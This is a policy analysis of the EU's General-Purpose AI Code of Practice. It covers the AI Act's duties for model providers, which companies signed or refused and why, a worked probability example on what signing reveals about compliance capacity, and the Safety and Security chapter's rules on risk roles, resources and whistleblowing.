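# What signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows about a company's internal compliance capacity

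## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and what signing the Code means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer large AI models in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code and follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most large American developers signed the Code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

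Part of the Code covers who in a company is responsible for a model's most serious risks, what staff and money those people have, and who checks their work. The Code is therefore a chance to see whether European rules gave safety staff at American companies new jobs and powers, or whether the companies relabelled existing arrangements. Much of the answer depends on what the law requires of every company, whether or not it signs, and what signing adds.

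### Duties under the Act

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing went into training a model.

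The duties fall on the provider, the company (or its EU subsidiary) that is legally answerable for a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four of them for every provider:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, ready for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) and national authorities on request;
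- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' refusals to have their work mined for data;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

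Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office,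 and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

Every duty on that list falls on the company. Article 55 does not require it to appoint a risk officer, set up a committee or have a particular person approve a release. So if EU rules led American companies to create such posts, they almost certainly did so through the Code or a company's own view of what compliance requires.

### The 10^25 threshold

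The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk group. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

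A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will, under Article 52 as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

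It is unclear how many companies are over the threshold. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank interface, report that the Code's drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers at any one time, while about 33 models were already over the threshold in July 2025. They call this a notable discrepancy, but it may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts models, and a single large developer can have several models over the threshold. Either way, the group is small and includes the American companies relevant here.

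### Where the Code came from

The Act's language is broad on purpose. It requires "state of the art" evaluation without defining it, because a more exact rule would soon be out of date. European standards bodies normally supply the missing detail, but they take years, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says standards for these models will arrive in August 2027 or later. Until then, codes of practice under Article 56 of the Act fill the gap.

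The AI Office ran the drafting, which took eleven months. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, among them model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Soder and Prović count four rounds of workshops and written comments. Companies that would later have to decide whether to sign therefore had input into the text but did not write it.

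The Code has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter has one, to keep documentation on a standard form and provide it when the AI Office or a company building on the model requests it. The Copyright chapter also has one, to maintain and apply a copyright policy. The other ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they assess, limit and accept systemic risk and who is responsible for this. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a Model Report on its risks and safeguards. Almost everything in the Code that concerns a company's internal organisation is in this chapter.

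On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, which represents the member states, made its own assessment, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that both have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Code as non-binding, and its legal status is weaker than that of the standards it stands in for. A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats it as compliant on the points the standard covers. Under Article 53, a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but it must still show that it complies.

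### What changes when a company signs

Signing the Code is easy. A provider completes a form and emails it to the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the signing process specifies that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, should sign. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office accepted that companies might need time to put everything in place, such as the cybersecurity measures, and undertook to treat those that had not fully implemented the Code straight after signing as acting in good faith. A signature dated August 2025 was therefore a promise to implement the Code, and the only internal approval it proves is that of the person who signed.

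Companies that sign get a simpler relationship with the Commission, which focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code and promises them more trust, more legal certainty and less administrative work. A company that opts out of a chapter loses those advantages for the duties in that chapter, as xAI has for transparency and copyright.

A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. The Commission expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, and suggests a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and model access, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. In practice, the Code is also the standard for judging companies that rejected it. Soder and Prović expected this to make signing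 the practical route for most providers, and call the Code's procedures "quasi-binding".

Article 101 of the AI Act lists four grounds for fines: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for documents or information (or answering it misleadingly), failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not among them. If a signatory let one of its promised risk roles lapse, the Commission would have to show that the lapse breached the Act itself, which could be difficult because Article 55 does not mention internal roles.

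The same article still gives the Code some force in two ways. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when setting a fine, although it is unclear from the text whether this would lower a signatory's fine or raise it for one that broke its commitments. A misleading answer to a formal request is also punishable, whatever the subject. If a company answered such a request by citing an oversight committee that never met, it would face a legal risk that it would not face for exaggerating in a blog post.

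The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent across companies. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security and Copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The meetings are useful to compliance staff because companies and the regulator settle there what vague measures mean, but membership is not evidence that anyone at a company has gained new authority.

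### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

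Signatories that set up roles and procedures between August 2025 and August 2026 did so in anticipation of enforcement, before any penalty was available. Some of that work may have been real preparation, and some may have been the least that a cooperative regulator would accept.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, and the first requests went out that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for misleading replies. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also demand corrective steps and, in an extreme case, have a model taken off the market.

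The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could in principle face a fine of €3 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to find intent or negligence, give the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

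### Three levels of compliance capacity

Compliance capacity here means the people, authority, money, information and procedures a company needs to meet a legal duty and prove that it has done so. Signing the Code might be evidence of this capacity at three levels, which are easy to confuse.

The lowest level is a role named on paper. Measure 8.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to describe the allocation in their Safety and Security Framework. A company can do this by writing a job title beside each responsibility, and the person with that title may already have been doing the work. Even this was not straightforward. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI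 Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's measures on allocating responsibility. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification.

A role is worth more when it comes with staff and money, and Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate resources, including colleagues, a budget, and access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers need time on the same chips that product teams want. Outsiders can find the job titles in a company's Framework, but they can seldom find out how many people work under each role or how long the testers had with a model before launch.

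A further level of compliance capacity is a role with the authority to stop a release. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. That duty, like those in Article 55, falls on the company as a whole, so a company could meet it with a safety committee whose refusal is final or with a chief executive who listens to the safety team and then decides alone. Good evidence of such a role would be a release that a company delayed or changed because someone with the authority to object did so, ideally when commercial pressure favored releasing as planned.

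A company can have one of these without the others. A large, well-funded testing team may only have the power to advise, and a board committee with a veto may depend entirely on the product side for its information.

Finding a role at any level also doesn't show that the Code created it. Soder and Prović point out that the Safety and Security Framework mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, but with more specific requirements, such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. In their view, the Code was designed more to give legal weight to emerging norms than to export new rules. If they are right, a reasonable first guess is that companies like these two relabelled what they already had, and any effect of the Code will appear in details missing from their earlier policies.

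## Who signed, who refused, and how much a signature shows

Seven of the eight best-known American and European developers of large AI models have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters, xAI signed only Safety and Security, and Meta signed none. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories either.

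| Company | What it signed | Date announced or listed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | All three chapters | Listed 1 August 2025 | None on the Commission's list |
| Anthropic | All three chapters | Announced late July 2025 | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and builds on Anthropic's own policy |
| Google | All three chapters | Announced 30 July 2025 | The final text is closer to Europe's economic goals, though Google still fears it will slow AI there |
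| Microsoft | All three chapters | Listed 1 August 2025 | None on the Commission's list |
| Mistral | All three chapters | Listed 1 August 2025 | None on the Commission's list |
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Announced July 2025, about a week before Meta's refusal | The Code reinforces safety measures OpenAI already had |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Announced 31 July 2025 | Supports the safety chapter, objects to the rest |
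| Meta | Nothing | Refused 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the AI Act |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Nothing | Not on the list | None on the Commission's list |

Companies had about three weeks to decide whether to sign. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission asked providers with models already on the market to sign before 1 August, when it published its first list of signatories. Three weeks is too short to hire a risk team or set up a working committee. Drafts had circulated for months, so a company could have started earlier, but a signature from that summer mostly reflects what a company already had or intended to build.

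### Changes to the list

The European Commission's list of signatories has changed, though not for any company in the table. It had 26 names on 4 August 2025, plus xAI. By 17 April 2026 it had 28, with Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa added and Re-AuditIA gone. On 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office could start to enforce the rules, it had 21, plus xAI. Eight names had gone since April (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The same 21 names were there on 9 September 2026.

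The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. The companies could have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time. They could also have left the list without leaving the Code, because the Commission lists only signatories that agree to publication, according to its FAQ on signing. Or the Commission may have removed ineligible companies, since only a provider or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model may sign, and some of the eight may never have been either. The removals came in the last months before fines became possible, which fits withdrawal and the removal of ineligible companies equally well. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so the fall from 26 to 21 is not a sign that major companies lost confidence in the Code.

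Most of the remaining 21 also matter little to the question of risk roles. Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company, ServiceNow sells business software, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. The drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers. The Commission's list does not mark which signatories make models with systemic risk, but they are probably the six full signatories in the table, though the number could be slightly higher or lower. A company without such a model may still sign the chapter if it names the models it will apply the measures to. For most of the others, signing is mainly a commitment about documentation and copyright.

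Press reports that 26 companies had signed were accurate, but probably only about seven companies, including xAI, had promised to allocate responsibility for severe risks.

### Why companies signed

OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their decisions to sign by pointing to what they already did. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said that signing "reinforces" safety and transparency measures it had pioneered over several years. It listed its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for severe risks, first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025. It also listed its system cards (reports on each major model's abilities and risks), its public hub of safety test results and its network of outside testers. It said this work had helped inform the Code.

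Anthropic said that the Safety and Security Frameworks required by the Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. It had first published the policy almost two years earlier and revised it several times. Anthropic asked for flexibility, arguing that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks named in the Code and that different risks need different methods.

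Neither statement mentions creating a new post, committee or approval to comply. This fits the guess that the Code relabelled existing arrangements at these two companies. It is fairly weak evidence, though, because a company that wants to look responsible has good reason to present a new legal commitment as something it already does, and would probably have written much the same announcement even if its lawyers had found many gaps to fill.

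OpenAI's announcement also promoted its business in Europe. It launched the European "OpenAI for Countries" programme, which included data centres, AI in schools, work with governments and national start-up funds. It also noted that EU countries were among OpenAI's largest markets for subscribers and business customers. OpenAI had also offered to join consortia for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", large publicly supported computing centres. A company that hoped to win European governments as customers and partners had a strong reason to sign the code, regardless of how capable its safety staff were.

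Google signed with reservations. In Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment there. An Alphabet executive had said in February 2025 that the draft's requirements on copyright and outside testing went too far, according to Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*.

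Mistral, the French developer, also signed despite its doubts. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European AI companies had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, which the Commission declined. Mistral signed the whole Code within weeks.

A signature is a poor guide to what a company thought of the Code, because companies could dislike the rules and still sign. Google accepted the Copyright chapter even though its early complaint about copyright was close to the one xAI made when it turned the chapter down.

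### What xAI still has to prove

xAI explained its choice in a post on X on 31 July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

xAI signed only part of the Code. It has the same documentation and copyright duties as every other provider, but it cannot use the Code to show that it meets them. Full signatories can follow the Code's measures and complete its Model Documentation Form, a standard template. xAI has to choose its own measures and persuade the AI Office that they are enough, and the AI Office may also ask about changes xAI makes to a model after release. The rules for the public summary of training content are the same for xAI as for other providers.

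xAI still made the same commitments on severe risks as OpenAI and Google: to write a Safety and Security Framework, allocate the four risk responsibilities and send Model Reports to the AI Office. "Partly signed" is therefore a misleading description of xAI when discussing risk roles, because it signed the part that covers them. Its signature does not show whether its internal arrangements match these commitments.

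### Meta's case for refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two main complaints, that the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers and that it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to The Decoder, he also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

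The European Commission replies, in its questions and answers on the Code, that the Code imposes no obligations and does not add to or extend those in the Act. This is legally correct, because nobody has to sign. But Kaplan has a point about the content. Measure 8.1, for instance, requires four risk roles, while Article 55 mentions none, so a company that signs commits itself to details the Act leaves open.

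The evidence for his complaint about legal uncertainty is more mixed. Refusing to sign arguably brings more uncertainty, since Meta has to find its own way to prove compliance without knowing whether the AI Office will accept it. But in October 2026 the Commission was still clarifying how to read Measure 8.1, so companies that signed in July 2025 committed themselves to a text whose meaning was unsettled.

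In February 2025, before the text was final, Kaplan called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it in that form, Deccan Herald reports. He also said that the United States had an administration prepared to defend American technology companies. The drafters later changed the text, but Meta still refused to sign, which suggests that much of its objection was to the approach as a whole. Kaplan's public statement is too general to show which measures Meta objected to most, or whether the safety measures were among them.

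By the end of July 2026, Meta had signed the EU's separate Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers marking and labelling AI-made images, video, audio and text. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, linked the decision to labelling work the company had been doing since February 2024. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories also includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or Amazon, even though Amazon signed the code Meta refused. This pattern suggests that companies sign the codes that suit their products and what they already do, and that a signature is not simply a measure of how responsible a company is.

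In September 2026 Meta and xAI also joined a voluntary White House accord under which AI companies promise internal controls and outside auditors. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the European rules. So Meta was willing to make public promises about internal controls where no regulator could fine it.

The absence of the Chinese developers is harder to interpret. The Commission planned to invite every provider with existing or planned operations in the EU to sign, but its list doesn't distinguish companies that studied the Code and refused from those that never answered. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have the same duties as Meta for any model they place on the EU market, and their absence from the list shows nothing about their internal safety arrangements.

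### Criticism from the US government

The US government opposed the Code before and after publication. American diplomats in Brussels wrote to the Commission and several European governments to complain about a draft, according to MLex's *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that on 30 July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said leading American companies were being forced to sign to get access to the European market. A former EU policymaker strongly disputed his account.

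If Kratsios were right, a signature would show almost nothing about a company beyond its wish to sell in Europe. There is some evidence against him. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that American companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and that their attitude had not changed with the new administration. The official had an interest in saying this, as Kratsios did in saying the opposite. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence, because the company still had a legal route to the EU market. Companies therefore had a choice, although the Commission made signing the easier option by promising signatories closer cooperation and warning others to expect more questions.

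### Reasons that have nothing to do with capacity

A company with a weak safety function can still benefit from signing in several ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission also gave signatories a year of good-faith treatment while they implemented the Code, and offered to work with them so that new models could reach the EU market without delays. A company that was badly behind on compliance would have valued that year more than one that was ready.

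Some signatories have since faced closer scrutiny. By November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But companies decided whether to sign in July 2025, based on what they expected then.

Signing also has a reputational benefit, because the Commission publishes signatories' names. Business customers in Europe who build on a model have legal duties of their own, so they may prefer a supplier on the list. Not being on it could be awkward for a company that hopes to sell to European governments, as OpenAI did.

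Signing also requires little at first, because the AI Office does not inspect a company's safety team before adding it to the list of signatories. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. Until it does, a company with weak compliance capacity can sign and hope to avoid close scrutiny.

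Companies may also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to safety, and copyright is the clearest. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories that scrape the web have to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated programs may not collect. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, they must also find and follow other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that are widely used. The Act already requires every provider to respect rightsholders' opt-outs, whether or not it signs, but a company that doesn't sign avoids a written promise about particular methods, which a rightsholder could quote in a lawsuit. A company with excellent tests for dangerous capabilities might therefore still decline to sign on the advice of its copyright lawyers.

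Open weights could be another reason to refuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall copies or control what others do with them, so any commitment about safeguards after release is harder to keep. Meta was known for releasing its Llama models this way when it refused to sign. But Kaplan's reported complaints do not include open weights, and Mistral, which has also released many models with open weights, signed the whole code.

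### A worked example

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a signature should change someone's mind. Here, a company is "strong" if its safety function already has the people, authority and resources that the Safety and Security chapter requires, and "weak" if it does not. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be strong as weak, and that 90% of strong companies and 60% of weak ones would sign.

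Of 200 such companies, 100 are strong and 100 are weak. Ninety strong companies and 60 weak ones sign, so 90 of the 150 signatories are strong, or 60%. Ten strong companies and 40 weak ones refuse, so 10 of the 50 refusers are strong, or 20%. The observer's estimate of the chance that a company is strong therefore rises from 50% to 60% if it signs and falls to 20% if it refuses.

On these numbers, a refusal is much stronger evidence about a company's compliance capacity than a signature. Most companies sign whether their capacity is strong or weak, so one more signature adds little information, while strong companies rarely refuse. This makes it tempting to draw firm conclusions about Meta, which refused to sign.

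But the calculation assumes that companies decide only on the basis of their capacity. If 20% of each group would refuse over copyright, politics or something else unrelated to safety, that accounts for 20 strong and 20 weak companies. Of the 80 left in each group, 8 strong companies and 32 weak ones refuse, at the same rates as before. Strong companies then make up 28 of the 80 refusers, or 35%. If half of each group would refuse for unrelated reasons, the share is 44%, close to the observer's starting estimate.

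A signature is weaker evidence of compliance capacity when companies have unrelated reasons to sign. If half of the strong companies and half of the weak ones would sign for market access or reputation alone, 95 strong companies and 80 weak ones sign, and the probability that a signatory is strong is only 54%.

| Assumption about each group | Belief that the company is strong after it signs | Belief after it refuses |
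|---|---|---|
| Only capacity matters | 60% | 20% |
| 20% refuse for unrelated reasons | 60% | 35% |
| 50% refuse for unrelated reasons | 60% | 44% |
| 50% sign for unrelated reasons | 54% | 20% |
| 25% refuse and 50% sign for unrelated reasons | 53% | 44% |

The last row is probably closest to the situation in July 2025, when companies had strong commercial reasons to sign and, less often, real legal and political reasons to refuse. Under those assumptions, neither signing nor refusing changes the observer's estimate by more than six percentage points.

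Meta may well have refused to sign for reasons unrelated to its safety function. It had objected in public for months, had political support at home and gave no sign that safety testing was the obstacle. Its refusal should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of that function only slightly.

How much a signature shows also depends on how confident an observer already was in the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published detailed safety policies before the Code existed, so an observer might already have been 90% confident that they were strong. With the original 90% and 60% signing rates, their signatures raise that confidence only to about 93%. Signatures are most useful for judging companies that outsiders know little about, though a published Safety and Security Framework with names, powers and procedures would be far more useful.

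### Selection

The example also shows why it is hard to credit the Code with improving safety functions. In the example, strong companies sign more often because signing takes less work for them. A company that already tests its models for severe risks and has a policy on when to hold back a release can adapt what it has, while a company without these things has to build them or take a risk. So if signatories later turn out to have better risk roles than Meta, the gap may have existed before anyone signed.

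A signature could be excellent evidence of a company's compliance capacity without being any evidence that European rules produced it. The more reliably signing identifies companies that already had strong compliance capacity, the less it shows that the Code gave it to them.

Comparing each company with its own earlier arrangements avoids most of this problem, because the company's reasons for signing are the same on both sides. But drafting of the Code began in July 2024, and companies may have changed their policies in expectation of it. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the Code came out, and attributes the update to the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges from an international summit in May 2024. If the drafts also influenced that revision, a comparison that starts in July 2025 would treat an effect of the Code as part of OpenAI's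 earlier arrangements.

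## The roles and sign-offs the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is fairly specific about roles and vague about sign-offs. It describes what kind of executive or committee should hold each responsibility for systemic risk, and gives sample job titles. But it doesn't name anyone who has to approve a release, and each company decides whose approval its own safety documents need.

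### Who holds each responsibility

Commitment 8 covers clear responsibilities (Measure 8.1), resources (Measure 8.2) and a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Under Measure 8.1, signatories define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the company. The chapter's glossary treats a list that follows the word "including" as a minimum, so a company needs at least these four:

- oversight, which means overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk;
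- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which means helping with that work and checking on it;
- assurance, which means telling the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate, after internal and, "as appropriate", external checks.

The chapter calls a company's top leadership the "management body". Its executive function sets strategy and runs the company, and its supervisory function oversees the executives. In an American company, these are roughly the senior officers and the board of directors. The match is inexact because the glossary refers to a formal body under national company law, and a head of research at an American company usually doesn't sit on one. The operational teams are below the top leadership, along with internal and external auditors if the company has them.

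A company can divide the four responsibilities among these levels to suit its structure. Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Sample office-holders | Lighter version for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Risk committee, audit committee | One board member |
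| Ownership | Senior executives who also run the work that creates the risk, with duties passed down to operational managers | Head of Research, Head of Product | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one senior executive who does not run research or product development | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework | One senior executive, with no explicit ban on other duties |
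| Assurance | A relevant party with an internal audit team or equivalent behind it, and outside auditors as appropriate | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, a sub-committee | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself |

The American signatories are too large to use the last column.

Banks divide responsibility for risk in a similar way. Business units own the risks they take, a separate risk department monitors those risks, and internal auditors check both. It makes sense for the head of product to be responsible for a dangerous capability in the product, because the people who run the work are the ones who can change it. But they also gain most from a launch, so the arrangement depends on a monitoring executive who is willing and able to contradict them.

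This is why the strictest rule in Commitment 8 is the one that keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development. But the rule is part of the model arrangement, not the basic duty. A company that gave the monitoring role to its head of research would lose the presumption that it meets Measure 8.1, but it could still argue that its own division of work met the measure. The rule also covers only the executive's responsibilities, so a chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants the launch and can dismiss them.

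Meeting Measure 8.1 does not prove compliance with the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers one.

It seems some companies would also have had to change something, most likely in audit, to follow the model arrangement. *EU AI Act*, a briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, warned that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and ideas of responsibility. This is modest evidence, because law firms earn money from resolving such conflicts.

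### Staff, money and time

Measure 8.2 requires a company's top leadership to oversee the resources for these responsibilities, but it gives no figures. The resources must be appropriate for the risks, so a company could defend a team of ten or two hundred.

An appendix on testing is much more concrete. It suggests that testers should have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used test for the risk, or have worked in the field for three years. They should get enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, help from engineers, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix says that at least 20 business days of testing time is appropriate for most risks and testing methods.

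The company must describe in its Model Report the access and resources its testers received. It has no similar duty to report its chief risk officer's budget or the size of its audit team. Unless the AI Office asks, it therefore gets better evidence about the testers' resources than about anyone else's.

The chapter also requires outside testers, with two exceptions. A company can go without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside testing differs from external assurance, in which an auditor examines how the company manages risk rather than the model itself. The text would probably allow a company to have outside testers but no outside auditor.

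### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, so that people with risk responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The text then lists seven examples of what this looks like:

- leaders explain the Safety and Security Framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking;
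- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to;
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are indicators, and a company does not promise to meet each one. Under Measure 3.5, however, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. On paper, the Code therefore protects these evaluators more firmly than employees who report the same problem.

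Employees may have separate protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code leaves intact. The independent experts who led the drafting thought this was not enough. In a statement published with the chapter, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and the same rights people have when reporting to national authorities.

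### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

The European Commission published its study of Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to fine. By then signatories should already have allocated the roles. The official catalogue lists the author as the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which includes the AI Office, and names no individual researchers.

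The study interprets Commitment 8 and identifies what providers should prioritise when they implement it. Its legal analysis considers each term's ordinary meaning, its purpose, and the surrounding text and related law. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a rule should not burden people more than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect). The study then compares the three measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses both steps to derive priorities for each measure and, for Measure 8.1 only, a detailed checklist.

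The study treats all four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 as compulsory, so a company can't leave assurance unassigned even if it thinks it doesn't need any.

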